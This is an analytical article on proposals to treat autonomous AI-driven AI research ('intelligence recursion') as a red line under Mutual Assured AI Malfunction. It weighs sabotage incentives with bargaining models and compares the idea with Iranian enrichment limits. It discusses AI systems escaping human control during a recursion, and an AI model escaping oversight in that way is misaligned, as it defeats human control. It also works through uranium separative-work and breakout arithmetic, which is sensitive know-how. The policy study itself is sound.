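# Intelligence recursion as a red line in mutual-deterrence proposals for AI development

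## What intelligence recursion is and why it was proposed as a red line

An intelligence recursion is AI research and development in which a population of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human researchers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) defined the term in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on advanced AI and national security. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation. Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, when the paper came out. They predicted that no great power would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, and that each would threaten to sabotage any project that looked like an attempt to do so. They named this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which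 nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other in reply.

A red line is a stated limit that, if crossed, will bring a stated or implied response. Hendrycks now argues that states could draw one at intelligence recursion. Critics doubt that a government could define the limit clearly, detect a crossing in time, or make its threat believable.

### Definition and illustration

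Hendrycks and colleagues define recursion as "fully autonomous" AI research and development, which they distinguish from the AI-assisted research that developers already do. In AI-assisted research, people still direct or check the work, however much of it AIs perform. A laboratory whose AIs write nearly all the code has therefore not begun a recursion if its staff still choose the experiments and read the results.

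Hendrycks and colleagues ask the reader to imagine an AI that does AI research at 100 times the pace of a human. Its developer then makes 10,000 copies, which together do the work of a million researchers. They suppose that this would make research only ten times faster overall, which would still put a decade of AI progress into one year. The gap between a million and ten could account for limits that extra researchers cannot remove, such as the computing time that experiments need. However, they give no reason in this illustration to expect a speed-up of ten times rather than two, and estimates of how fast a recursion would run differ widely.

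Hendrycks explained the idea more plainly in *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (2025), a Lawfare podcast by Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja. He said OpenAI had perhaps 200 researchers at the time. A recursion might give it 100,000 world-class ones, each working around the clock at 100 times human speed. It might then reach superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, in, say, a year. Hendrycks traced the idea of recursion back many decades, to Alan Turing among others.

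Some heads of AI companies describe similar plans. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja quote Dario Amodei of Anthropic on how AIs that help make smarter AIs could turn a temporary lead into a durable one, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade's research in a year or a month. They conclude that most of the leading companies are planning for a recursion. The two remarks don't establish this, since both men could be describing research that people still supervise. But they show that the companies expect AI to speed up its own development, and a rival government has to plan around that expectation whether or not it is right.

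The speed-up matters mostly because it can turn a short lead into a large one. Wildeford and Delaney, who work on AI policy and wrote *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* in answer to the paper, pointed out that China was only about six months behind the United States, and that neither country had opened a large gap between 2022 and 2025. They doubted that one would appear suddenly, and added that a country that fell behind could steal the leader's model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained AI. A commenter defending the paper beneath their article agreed that a gap that stayed small would give neither side much reason for sabotage, but added that a lead of the same number of months matters more when progress is faster. If the leader starts a recursion at ten times the old pace and its rival reaches the same starting point six months later, the leader will by then have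 made as much progress as five years at the old pace would have produced.

### The two dangers

The first danger is that the rival succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of advantage that a state might gain from much better AI. A state with what they call subnuclear dominance could subdue its adversaries without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that destroyed a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A state with a strategic monopoly would have so large a lead that even nuclear powers could no longer resist it.

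A strategic monopoly would require a way around the second strike, a country's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after being attacked. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI might provide one by finding submarines hidden in the ocean, locating mobile missile launchers, or making missile defence work, but they do not claim that any of these is close. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (artificial superintelligence), his 2025 post launching the paper, Hendrycks concedes that undermining mutual assured destruction is a high bar. Wildeford and Delaney think that countries could probably harden their nuclear forces enough to keep a credible second strike without leading in AI.

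The case for alarm does not depend on any one of these weapons, because Hendrycks and colleagues see superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military research. A government would therefore have to worry about inventions that nobody has thought of yet. Promises of restraint would not help much. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

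The other danger is that the rival loses control of the AI it builds. During a recursion, AIs would have wide freedom to design their successors, with little human oversight. Hendrycks and Khoja think this raises the risk that no state could control the result. They cite the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who says there is no good record of less intelligent things controlling more intelligent ones. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that the three most cited AI researchers, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, all think people might lose control of such a process. These are expert opinions about something that has never happened, so they are a better reason to take the risk seriously than to assign it a particular probability.

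The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* combines the two dangers into a dilemma. A state that builds superintelligence could undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control, and everyone's security if it loses control. The rivals are worse off either way, so they have a motive to stop the project before they know which outcome to expect. This argument is the strongest part of the proposal, because a rival government could hardly judge from outside whether the developer's safety measures would hold.

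The fear of monopoly depends on the size of the lead, so it shrinks if two countries advance side by side, but the fear of losing control remains whoever is ahead. Hendrycks and Khoja note that loss of control would give even the developer's allies reason to worry. A government that believed AI progress would soon run into diminishing returns would have less reason for either fear. Hendrycks argued in the podcast that such a government would have to bet that few breakthroughs remain for extra intelligence to find, and he does not expect states to accept that bet.

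### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and its escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues expect sabotage because they think leaders would find the alternative worse. They note that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place. The examples show that fear of a rival's growing power can lead people to consider an attack, but not that it leads them to launch one.

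Hendrycks and Khoja's other reason is that AI projects are easy to disrupt. They say that leading developers need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in datacenters too large and hot to hide easily underground, that most of these developers have lax security, and that their chip supply chains are fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would take years and slow the developer down in the meantime. They call any attack that disables a rival's AI project, from covert interference to a strike on a datacenter, a "maiming attack".

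An escalation ladder is a series of responses in order of severity. This one starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage to degrade a rival's training runs (the long computations that produce a model), and then open cyberattacks. If these fail, some leaders may contemplate physical strikes on datacenters, although Hendrycks and colleagues think such strikes are probably unnecessary. In dire circumstances, states might go further and threaten assets unrelated to AI.

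Setting out the escalation ladder in advance is meant to let the lower steps do most of the deterring. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a state could use small interventions to signal rising discomfort, and that a rival would reveal its intentions if it ignored them and hardened its project. Hendrycks and colleagues also recommend building datacenters far from cities, so that an attack on one would do less harm to civilians, and letting rivals see more of what goes on inside. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, a minimal version of MAIM needs no treaty, while the more stable versions include verification and enforcement.

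Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) examined the scheme for the research organisation RAND within days of its publication, in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the three called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the description better fits the pursuit of total dominance. Wildeford and Delaney object that a maiming attack could itself cause dangerous escalation, so a country that threatened one might not dare to carry it out.

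### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging an act by changing what the other side expects to gain or lose from it. Deterrence by punishment threatens to harm the actor elsewhere, for example by destroying its cities. Deterrence by denial makes the act likely to fail. Swan's book review, *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to securing a car so that a thief, expecting little reward, looks for an easier target. In war, according to Nakao's *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (2019), denial disrupts the aggressor's forces and so raises the chance of defeating the attack, while punishment harms the aggressor by damaging what its civilians value.

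MAD deters by punishment. Even if nobody can stop the first missiles, the attacker expects retaliation. MAIM works mainly by denial. The developer expects rivals to disable its project before it succeeds, so that it will have spent heavily and have no superintelligence. Punishment plays a role only at the top of the escalation ladder, where states threaten assets outside AI. Wildeford and Delaney observe that the developer can use denial too, since a country that hardened its datacenters well enough could deter sabotage by making it unlikely to succeed.

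The timing also differs, since a nuclear power retaliates after an attack, whereas sabotage under MAIM would come while the rival was still building. Hendrycks and Khoja call this pre-emption and liken it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. Strategists usually reserve "pre-emption" for striking an enemy that is about to attack, and call it preventive action when a state uses force to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Sabotaging a research project fits the second term better, unless a recursion is so close to an attack that the distinction disappears. Hendrycks and colleagues did use the phrase "preventive sabotage".

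Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that in their view make MAD work, and they find that MAIM has none of them in the same form:

- a clear red line, namely the launch of nuclear weapons
- clear sight of the incoming attack
- certainty about who launched it
- weapons that survive the first strike
- a retaliatory strike that is very likely to succeed
- weapons that are hard to lose control of
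- a shared understanding of all this on both sides

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the list judges a scheme for prevention by the standards of retaliation. A state that aims to halt a project doesn't need weapons that survive a first strike, and the risk of sabotage may deter a developer even if it would never learn who was responsible. They are right about those two items, but much of the list still applies. A state that intends to stop a recursion must still know what counts as one, see it happening and expect its sabotage to work, and its rival must understand the threat beforehand. The possibility of losing control of AI makes the situation less stable than the nuclear one, but it also gives states another reason to intervene. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he had chosen the acronym largely to allude to MAD and that the two differ in many ways.

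### How the red line became explicit

The first version of the red line was less definite than later ones. Hendrycks and colleagues treated recursion mainly as a way people might lose control of AI, and in an appendix they listed fully autonomous AI research as one of three critical capabilities. They advised states to specify which AI projects they would find destabilising but left much of the detail to them. A TIME op-ed presenting the paper that week, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, described a scenario in which China reached "the cusp of recursively-improving superintelligence" and the United States threatened cyberattacks in response. A limit in that form depends on how close a rival is to a result, which an outsider can hardly measure.

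Later that month Hendrycks explained to Frazier and colleagues why some dangerous capabilities would make poor triggers. An AI with expert skill in virology would alarm governments because terrorists might use it, which gives the superpowers a reason to cooperate in keeping it from terrorists but not necessarily a reason to sabotage each other. Some cyber capabilities might give them a reason to do so. AI that made submarines easier to find would be more destabilising, and so would superintelligence, which might lead to many breakthroughs of the same kind. But he thought states might accept a process leading to superintelligence if it was multilateral or came with a clear agreement to share the benefits.

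Wildeford and Delaney objected that AI development has no event as unmistakable as a missile launch, so a country could advance in steps too small for any one to justify a response. Strategists call this salami tactics. Hendrycks replied beneath the article that "a fleet of thousands of AIs" doing fully automated AI research was "one such red line", the most concrete wording up to that point. He added that a recursion would probably take months, that rivals could detect and disrupt it, and that states could refine their red lines over time through official and unofficial talks.

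In September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja defended intelligence recursion as a red line. They wrote that disruption would clearly be warranted if "a huge fleet of AIs" in a rival state were engineering the next generation of AI with full autonomy. By contrast, they thought a threshold such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term whose meaning varies from speaker to speaker, had too little meaning to shape anyone's expectations.

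Hendrycks and Khoja also denied that deterrence always needs an exact line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, and Hendrycks and Khoja see no sign that any rival wants to find out. Courts work with words such as "reasonable" in much the same way. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a court can decide afterward what "reasonable" meant, but no court could settle such a question between two nuclear powers.

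The 2025 wording thus shifted the red line from being close to a result to carrying out an activity, which a rival has at least some chance of observing before the result arrives. Limiting one activity also leaves the rest of AI development unrestricted. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that tying sabotage to especially risky methods would push a determined rival towards less risky ones, and Hendrycks told Frazier that the powers could go on competing in robotics, chips and drones. The added words "thousands" and "huge" also imply a minimum number of AIs, which the original definition does not set. Neither word gives an inspector a number to apply, and "fully" leaves open how much human involvement would keep a project permitted.

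### Forecast or recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM largely as a description. They say in the abstract that it already describes the situation of the leading AI powers, and in the appendix that they are not advocating attacks. In the summary in their launch post, *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, they had predicted that states "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". In the corresponding sentence of the paper's expert edition, they make the narrower and milder prediction that states "may threaten to sabotage" destabilising projects for deterrence.

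Other statements read as advice. According to the op-ed in TIME, the United States "must make clear" that a rival's destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation, and should expand its capacity for cyberattack. The Center's advocacy arm, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, urged policymakers to put the strategy into action. Wildeford and Delaney complained that they could not tell whether the argument was meant as a prediction or a recommendation, and chose to assess it only as a prediction. A commenter on the launch post admired the paper overall but disliked its habit of presenting what its authors wanted as inevitable, and suspected an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy.

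A second reply beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article acknowledges that the paper could have been clearer and separates the two claims. The descriptive claim is that states can watch and cripple each other's large AI projects and have reasons to do so. The normative claim is that states should preserve this mutual vulnerability as the technology changes, for instance by not hardening their datacenters and keeping their computing power in a few places.

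The normative and descriptive claims about the red line should be judged separately, because the first depends on comparison with other policies, while the second can be checked against what governments do. A reader of the Center's newsletter relayed an objection from the writer Robert Wright that if AI is advancing as fast as the forecasts suggest, a rational adversary should already have been sabotaging American projects, and none appeared to be. Hendrycks had already given Frazier and colleagues a partial answer. He said he was describing where the world might be later and did not think China was yet thinking in these terms. He expected that to change as officials came to believe that AI could be as powerful as its developers expect.

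## Deciding whether a rival's recursion would justify preventive action

A government that sees a rival approaching a recursion has to decide whether to act before the rival becomes too strong to stop. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some leaders may turn to preventive action, and they cite *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) for the reasoning. In that paper, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states that reason correctly would still go to war. His answer explains why the leading state's promises would do little to calm its rival, and it gives a way to estimate how large a shift in power must be before attacking makes sense. The theory deals only with a state's interests. An attack that serves those interests may still be illegal or wrong, but one that doesn't would be hard to defend.

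### Why a coming shift in power can cause war

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would do better to agree in advance on roughly the division that fighting would produce. Fearon showed that such a settlement exists under very broad conditions, which leaves the question of why states sometimes fail to reach it.

One reason is private information. Fearon notes that in 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at about even. Japan knew its army better than Russia did, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's claims about its strength, and proving them might have revealed Japan's war plan. A developer with a powerful unreleased model would have similar trouble showing a rival how strong or weak the model was.

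The other reason is a commitment problem. Both sides may prefer a settlement to war, but no higher authority can enforce it, and one of them will later have a reason to break it. A state that expects to become much stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nothing will hold it to the promise once it is stronger. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while the odds are still good. Neither side has to be mistaken or malicious, and in Fearon's argument the states understand each other's motives perfectly. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies both explanations to superintelligence and treats commitment problems as the greater danger.

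*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several forms of commitment problem to a common cause, a large and rapid shift in the distribution of power. Such shifts operate in preventive wars, in attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. Permission to automate AI research resembles the Golan Heights because a state that lets its rival automate a little more may face a stronger rival at the next negotiation.

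Powell also showed that better information does not always prevent war. In the 1930s Britain made concessions to Hitler partly because it was unsure how much he wanted. As the uncertainty cleared, British leaders became more willing to fight, because they concluded that they could not live with any settlement he would accept. Transparency about AI projects would reassure a rival whose fears were unfounded, but it could also make a rival more willing to fight by confirming that a recursion was under way.

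### How large the shift must be

Suppose two states are dividing something worth 1 in total over all future years. The declining state would win a war with probability p if it fought now, but with a lower probability p′ if it fought next year or later. War costs each side c. A gain delayed by a year keeps only a fraction d of its value, where d is the discount factor. If d is 0.9, this year accounts for 1 − d, or a tenth, of the total.

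By fighting now, the declining state can expect p − c. If it waits, the rising state can at best let it have everything at stake this year, which is worth 1 − d. From next year the rising state could get 1 − p′ − c by fighting and will not settle for less, so the declining state can keep at most p′ + c. It therefore fights if

p − c > (1 − d) + d(p′ + c).

If p = 0.5, c = 0.1 and d = 0.9, fighting is worth 0.40 and waiting is worth 0.19 + 0.9p′, so the declining state fights if p′ would fall below about 0.23. For example, it fights if p′ is 0.1, because waiting is then worth 0.28, but holds back if p′ is 0.3, which makes waiting worth 0.46.

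The war at p′ = 0.1 leaves both sides worse off than a permanent even split, which would give each 0.50 instead of 0.40. But by next year the rising state could expect 0.80 from a war, so it would have no reason to keep to the split. The declining state foresees this and attacks.

The figure of 0.23 depends on a generous assumption about how the rising state will behave later. If the declining state expects the rising state to drive the hardest possible bargain after the shift, it expects to keep only p′ − c, and it will fight before the shift whenever p′ is below about 0.43. Between 0.23 and 0.43, whether it fights depends on its guess about how hard the rising state will bargain.

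The speed of the fall in p′ matters as well as its size. If p′ falls to 0.1 in three equal yearly steps instead of one, the rising state has three years in which to make concessions. If it conceded everything at stake in each of those years, waiting would be worth about 0.42, slightly more than fighting. Few states would concede that much, but if the whole fall came within a year, no concessions could make waiting worth more than fighting.

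The cost of war matters most between nuclear powers. With the other figures unchanged, if war costs each side more than about 0.21, the declining state should not fight even if it expects p′ to fall to zero. On these terms, a preventive war against a nuclear-armed developer would rarely make sense, so the realistic question is whether sabotage would be justified.

### Why sabotage is more tempting and has to be repeated

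Sabotage costs far less than war, but it may fail, and success only postpones the shift. Suppose that an attempt costs 0.003 and has a 60 per cent chance of delaying the shift by a year. Suppose also that the rival makes no special concessions, so that each side gets half of what is at stake each year until the shift. Afterwards the declining state gets p′ + c, as before. With c still at 0.1, its options are worth the following amounts:

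| Chance of winning after the shift (p′) | Fight now | Wait | Sabotage every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

At p′ = 0.3, sabotage is barely worthwhile and war is not. Sabotage is worthwhile when p′ is below about 0.34, and war only when p′ is below about 0.29. The gap between these thresholds widens as war becomes more destructive. If war would cost each side 0.3, it is never worthwhile, but sabotage still is when p′ would fall below about 0.14.

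That result assumes the sabotage does not start a war. If war costs 0.3 and p′ is 0.1, a chance of just over 1 per cent that an attempt led to war would cancel the gain from attempting sabotage. Whether a threat of sabotage is believable depends largely on this risk.

A successful attempt leaves the declining state facing the same choice a year later, so if sabotage was worth trying once, it is worth trying again. If each attempt has a 60 per cent chance of success, the chance of five successes in a row is about 8 per cent. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could rebuild destroyed datacenters or move its training elsewhere, and over several years it would probably get better at both. A delay would be worth more if the saboteur used it to catch up, because that would raise p′ permanently.

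In the bottom row, a bargain is possible. If the rival conceded about a twentieth more of one year's stake, the declining state would do as well by waiting as by sabotage. The problem is harder at p′ = 0.1, because yearly sabotage is worth much less than war, and each attempt would need about a 96 per cent chance of success to be worth as much. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge a version of this danger when they say that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models.

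Repeated sabotage, and the spying needed to aim it, would also be a continuing expense. Powell notes that a state may also fight because deterring an attack indefinitely would cost it more than trying to eliminate the threat. Slantchev's university lecture *The Causes of War* (2005) lists "costs of peace" among four reasons rational states fight. This expense is a reason to treat yearly sabotage as a way to gain time, and Hendrycks and colleagues say they do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

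If sabotage carries only small losses, that could also create a reason to strike first. Fearon compares the problem to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. He shows that no peace is self-enforcing if the advantage of attacking first exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting. When those losses are small, a much smaller advantage is enough. The advantage may be small in this case, though, because sabotaging a rival's project would not generally stop the rival from sabotaging yours, as a commenter defending the proposal observed beneath Wildeford and Delaney's article.

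### When the developer can hide its choice

A developer would have to choose to start a recursion by handing its research over to AIs, whereas the calculations so far treat the shift in power as given. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied shifts in power that come from deliberate military investment. If the other side can see the investment, peace holds, because the threat of preventive war deters the state from making it. If the investment can stay hidden, a state may hope to complete the shift before its rival can respond. The rival knows this and may attack on inconclusive evidence, as Debs and Monteiro argue the United States did in Iraq in 2003.

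Debs and Monteiro's theory of preventive war supports a red line at recursion if outsiders can see when a project crosses it, because the developer would then expect a response and could avoid provoking it. If outsiders can't see a crossing, the same threat could lead them to attack projects that haven't begun recursion. Debs and Monteiro found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely states are to use it against targets that are not arming. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend both better cyberattacks on AI projects and more transparency about them. On this theory, a state that improved its attacks without learning more about rival projects would be more likely to sabotage one that had not begun recursion.

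### Whether a recursion would bring dominance

The case for acting depends on how far p′ would fall. Hendrycks and colleagues think a fast recursion could produce a strategic monopoly, and even a slower one could put its owner well ahead of its rivals. Wildeford and Delaney's doubts concerned small leads, stolen models and surviving nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into superintelligence. This addresses only the doubt about small leads, and only if recursions run fast, which is still uncertain.

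In the later article *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney gives continued theft of models during a recursion as a reason for China to hold back, but adds that China might lack the computing power to compete even with the same models. Theft would in any case be an alternative to sabotage, because it raises p′ without stopping the leader. The commenter who defended the proposal counted stealing weights as a maiming attack because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

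The nuclear point is the most serious objection, and Fearon has made it himself. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, argues that AGI, which he uses to include superintelligence, is unlikely to end great powers' vulnerability to nuclear attack. A disarming first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right without ever being rehearsed under real conditions. The defender could make the task harder with decoys, random movements and systems cut off from outside networks. A missile shield would face similar problems, and a country whose missiles were blocked might smuggle warheads into its enemy's territory or deliver them by sea.

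Fearon argues that nuclear weapons turned conflict between major powers from a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, into something closer to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. This is why North Korea, with a tiny economy, is quite secure against invasion by far richer countries. If he is right, a rival's recursion would not greatly reduce a nuclear power's ability to protect its vital interests, however much richer or better armed the rival became. He concludes that fear of another state reaching AGI first does not justify attacks or an intensive arms race.

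Fearon anticipated the remaining fear, that AI could produce weapons nobody has yet imagined. He says that if one may assume any capability that physics allows, the only rational policy would be to try to destroy all AI work everywhere at once, including one's own government's. This is a persuasive warning against unlimited speculation, but it does not show that such weapons are impossible. Delaney also thinks that superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence, and expects that an attempt to disable an adversary's arsenal could still leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

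A nuclear power would have some time to respond while a rival built new defences. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that even if superintelligence designed a complete missile defence, how fast the rival could build it might depend on its existing industry. The nuclear power could use that time to add submarines or decoys, if it noticed the danger early enough.

Fearon's argument is therefore strong against the claim that a recursion would soon leave the United States, China or Russia helpless. It is much weaker against the claim that a recursion could bring subnuclear dominance. He accepts that AI could help a state seize less important territory, and that better targeting could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. These losses would be serious, but in the bargaining model they are only a moderate fall in p′, which might make sabotage attractive but would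 not make war worthwhile. Countries without nuclear weapons could lose far more, so they have the strongest reason to fear a recursion, but most of them have little power to stop one.

### Whether leaders would believe it

A state acts on its own estimate of p′, which may be too high or too low. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that the decision to attack depends less on how close AGI is than on what leaders believe about it. Even if a disarming first strike is technically out of reach, a government that thinks its rival is about to achieve one has the same motive to attack as if the danger were real, so Fearon's reassurance works only if officials accept it.

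The opposite error is also possible. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments treat AI training as normal and missile attacks on datacenters as outrageous, and that leaders would need great confidence in the theory of superintelligence to abandon this view. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals and prepare cyberattacks, and that Chinese analysts are probably as alert to the stakes as American ones. Their reply is convincing for espionage and preparation, but less so for an actual attack, which political leaders would have to approve.

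Delaney estimated the probability of each step, with the United States as the leader and China as the likely saboteur. He gives about 70 per cent to China expecting near-total loss of power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives 60 per cent to its carrying out attacks that delayed American AI by at least six months, and then 60 per cent to the United States backing down rather than risking a world war. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These are one analyst's judgements, and he says the last two affect each other, since China would be less willing to attack if it expected fierce retaliation. The estimates are still useful because they separate whether China would see the danger from whether it would act on it, and he is more confident of the first.

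Mueller adds that a country could see the danger and still prefer to follow. China might let American companies pay for the discoveries, steal what it could, and then try to put the technology to use faster than they did. Sabotage would undermine that plan by damaging the research China hoped to copy.

### Whether a bargain could remove the motive

Hendrycks and colleagues hope for an eventual bargain in which recursion proceeds slowly under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits. The theory of commitment problems shows that the promise to share benefits is the weak part of such a deal. Like any rising state, the leader could withdraw its promise of wealth or medicines once nobody was able to object. Delaney thinks it hard to imagine anything the United States could say or do beforehand that would bind it after it had gained a decisive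 advantage.

He suggests that the United States could give its AI a rule that forbids it to help overthrow foreign governments and requires it to block the building of any successor without the same rule. In principle, the assurance would then depend on the AI rather than on the government's promise. But the United States might be reluctant to accept such a strict constraint, and China would need a way to confirm that the AI had the rule and would follow it.

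The leader might also have little reason to exploit its advantage. Delaney distinguishes being able to win any confrontation from being able to win with negligible harm to oneself. A United States that could defeat China might still prefer trade to conquest, especially if a few Chinese warheads could reach American cities. This would reduce the threat, but China would be relying on the preferences of future American governments. In the bargaining model, this corresponds to the rising state leaving its rival the larger share of what both sides save by avoiding war, which makes waiting more attractive, though still risky.

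A more reliable bargain would keep p′ from falling. Both countries could have access to the most capable models, or each could keep the power to halt a shared project. Either arrangement would give the weaker side something it could use if the other broke the agreement, which a share of the profits would not. Mueller includes technology-sharing agreements and transparency among the ways to make peace more attractive than attack. Such a bargain would be a much larger concession for the leader than sharing profits, because it would give up the lead itself, and both sides would have to trust the means of verification.

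None of this would remove the fear of losing control, but the developer has as much to lose from that as its rival. If both governments believed, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, that a full-speed recursion with current safeguards would probably escape control, the developer would have its own reason not to start. The danger comes from a developer that thinks the risk is smaller, or would rather accept it than fall behind. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that competition could lead officials to tolerate a risk of more than 10 per cent. Evidence about the safeguards could narrow disagreement over the size of the risk. But a developer would still be willing to accept the risk as long as it feared being overtaken, so an agreement would have to stop its competitors as well.

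## What enrichment limits and breakout times show about drawing a line

Nuclear programmes are the closest test of red lines on a technology, because governments have spent decades setting limits on them and have sometimes bombed them. Hendrycks and Khoja liken MAIM to American efforts against Iran. Hendrycks and colleagues compare covert tampering with a training run to Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, and they want governments to track advanced AI chips as closely as enriched uranium. Iran is a fuller test now than when they wrote, because by December 2026 it had fought two wars with Israel and the United States, and international inspectors no longer knew where its enriched uranium was.

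### Why most of the work comes early

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium bomb. Enrichment raises that share by turning the uranium into a gas and spinning it in centrifuges, which separate the slightly lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less and some research reactors on 20 per cent, while weapons designers usually want about 90 per cent. Breakout time is how long a country would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kg of uranium-235 as its planning figure for one bomb, or about 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90 per cent.

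The percentages give a poor idea of how far a country has come. Engineers measure the effort in separative work units (SWU). For uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235, they define a value

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)).

If a plant turns F kilograms of feed into P kilograms of product and T kilograms of waste, known as tails, the work it does is

SWU = P·V(product) + T·V(tails) − F·V(feed).

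Suppose the tails contain 0.3 per cent uranium-235. To make 1 kg of uranium at 90 per cent, the plant needs 218.25 kg of natural uranium and discards 217.25 kg. The work is 1.758 + 217.25 × 5.771 − 218.25 × 4.869, or about 193 units. If the plant starts with uranium already at 5 per cent, it needs only 19.09 kg of feed, and the work falls to 1.758 + 18.09 × 5.771 − 19.09 × 2.650, or about 56 units. So 71 per cent of the work is done by the time the uranium reaches 5 per cent, and the plant has already discarded 199 of the 217 kg.

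The same calculation gives the distance left from other starting points. The last column assumes 5,060 centrifuges of Iran's oldest model, each doing 0.9 units of work a year.

| Starting material | Uranium needed for one bomb | Share of the work already done | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,060 kg | none | 14 months |
| 5 per cent | 530 kg | 71 per cent | 4 months |
| 20 per cent | 126 kg | 90 per cent | 6 weeks |
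| 60 per cent | 42 kg | 98 per cent | 10 days |

These times are for an ideal plant. A real operator would waste more uranium-235 and lose time rearranging its machines. Doubling the number of machines would halve every figure. Breakout time also excludes the work of turning the uranium into metal and building a device around it. Even so, a government that waited for 90 per cent before responding would act only after almost all of the enrichment was done.

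### Israel's line at 20 per cent

In September 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked the UN General Assembly to draw a red line before Iran finished the stage of enrichment that ends at 20 per cent, which in practice meant before it held enough 20 per cent uranium for one bomb. President Barack Obama drew his line at the weapon itself. Hymans and Gratias contend that Netanyahu's position implicitly treats having enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb as essentially equivalent to having a bomb. Netanyahu's line overstated how close Iran was to a usable weapon, but it left more time to respond than Obama's did.

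American statements had a different weakness. Officials had named only enrichment above 90 per cent as a decisive sign, and the Carnegie Endowment (2012) warned that Iran might therefore conclude that the United States would tolerate work on designing and testing a warhead.

Iran kept making 20 per cent uranium after the speech but turned part of it into oxide, the form used for fuel in a research reactor in Tehran. Its remaining stock of gas peaked at about 209 kg in January 2014, when an interim nuclear deal took effect. Iran then diluted about half of that stock and fed the rest into the oxide conversion process. Analysts commonly estimate that one bomb requires about 250 kg of gas, and by that measure Iran stayed below Israel's line. But the ideal plant in the calculation above would need only about 187 kg, less than Iran's peak stock. Whether Iran ever crossed the line therefore depends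 on how much uranium-235 one expects its plants to have wasted, so even a limit in kilograms needs an agreed method of calculation.

The line did seem to limit the stockpile it covered, but Iran meanwhile installed thousands more centrifuges, which shortened the time it would need to use that stockpile. Strategists call it hedging when a state moves as close to a weapon as it can without provoking an attack. The Washington Institute, a think tank, described Iran as expanding its capabilities while avoiding full-blown conflict with the West. The institute called for several red lines instead of one, because Iran could make its final move toward a weapon openly at declared sites or secretly elsewhere.

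James Lebovic was more sceptical of drawing lines. In *Red Lines and Green Lights* (2016), he argued that the first efforts to stop an Iranian bomb focused too much on setting a line, and that a preference for tangible indicators had long drawn attention away from what the other side wants. His point applies to Iran's hedging, because Iran could have held its stock of uranium gas either to build a bomb soon or to have something to bargain with.

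### Working back from a year

Under its 2015 agreement with six powers, Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, hold no more than 300 kg of that uranium as gas, and run no more than 5,060 of its oldest centrifuges at Natanz, its main enrichment site. The United States wanted these limits together to keep breakout time at a year or more for at least a decade.

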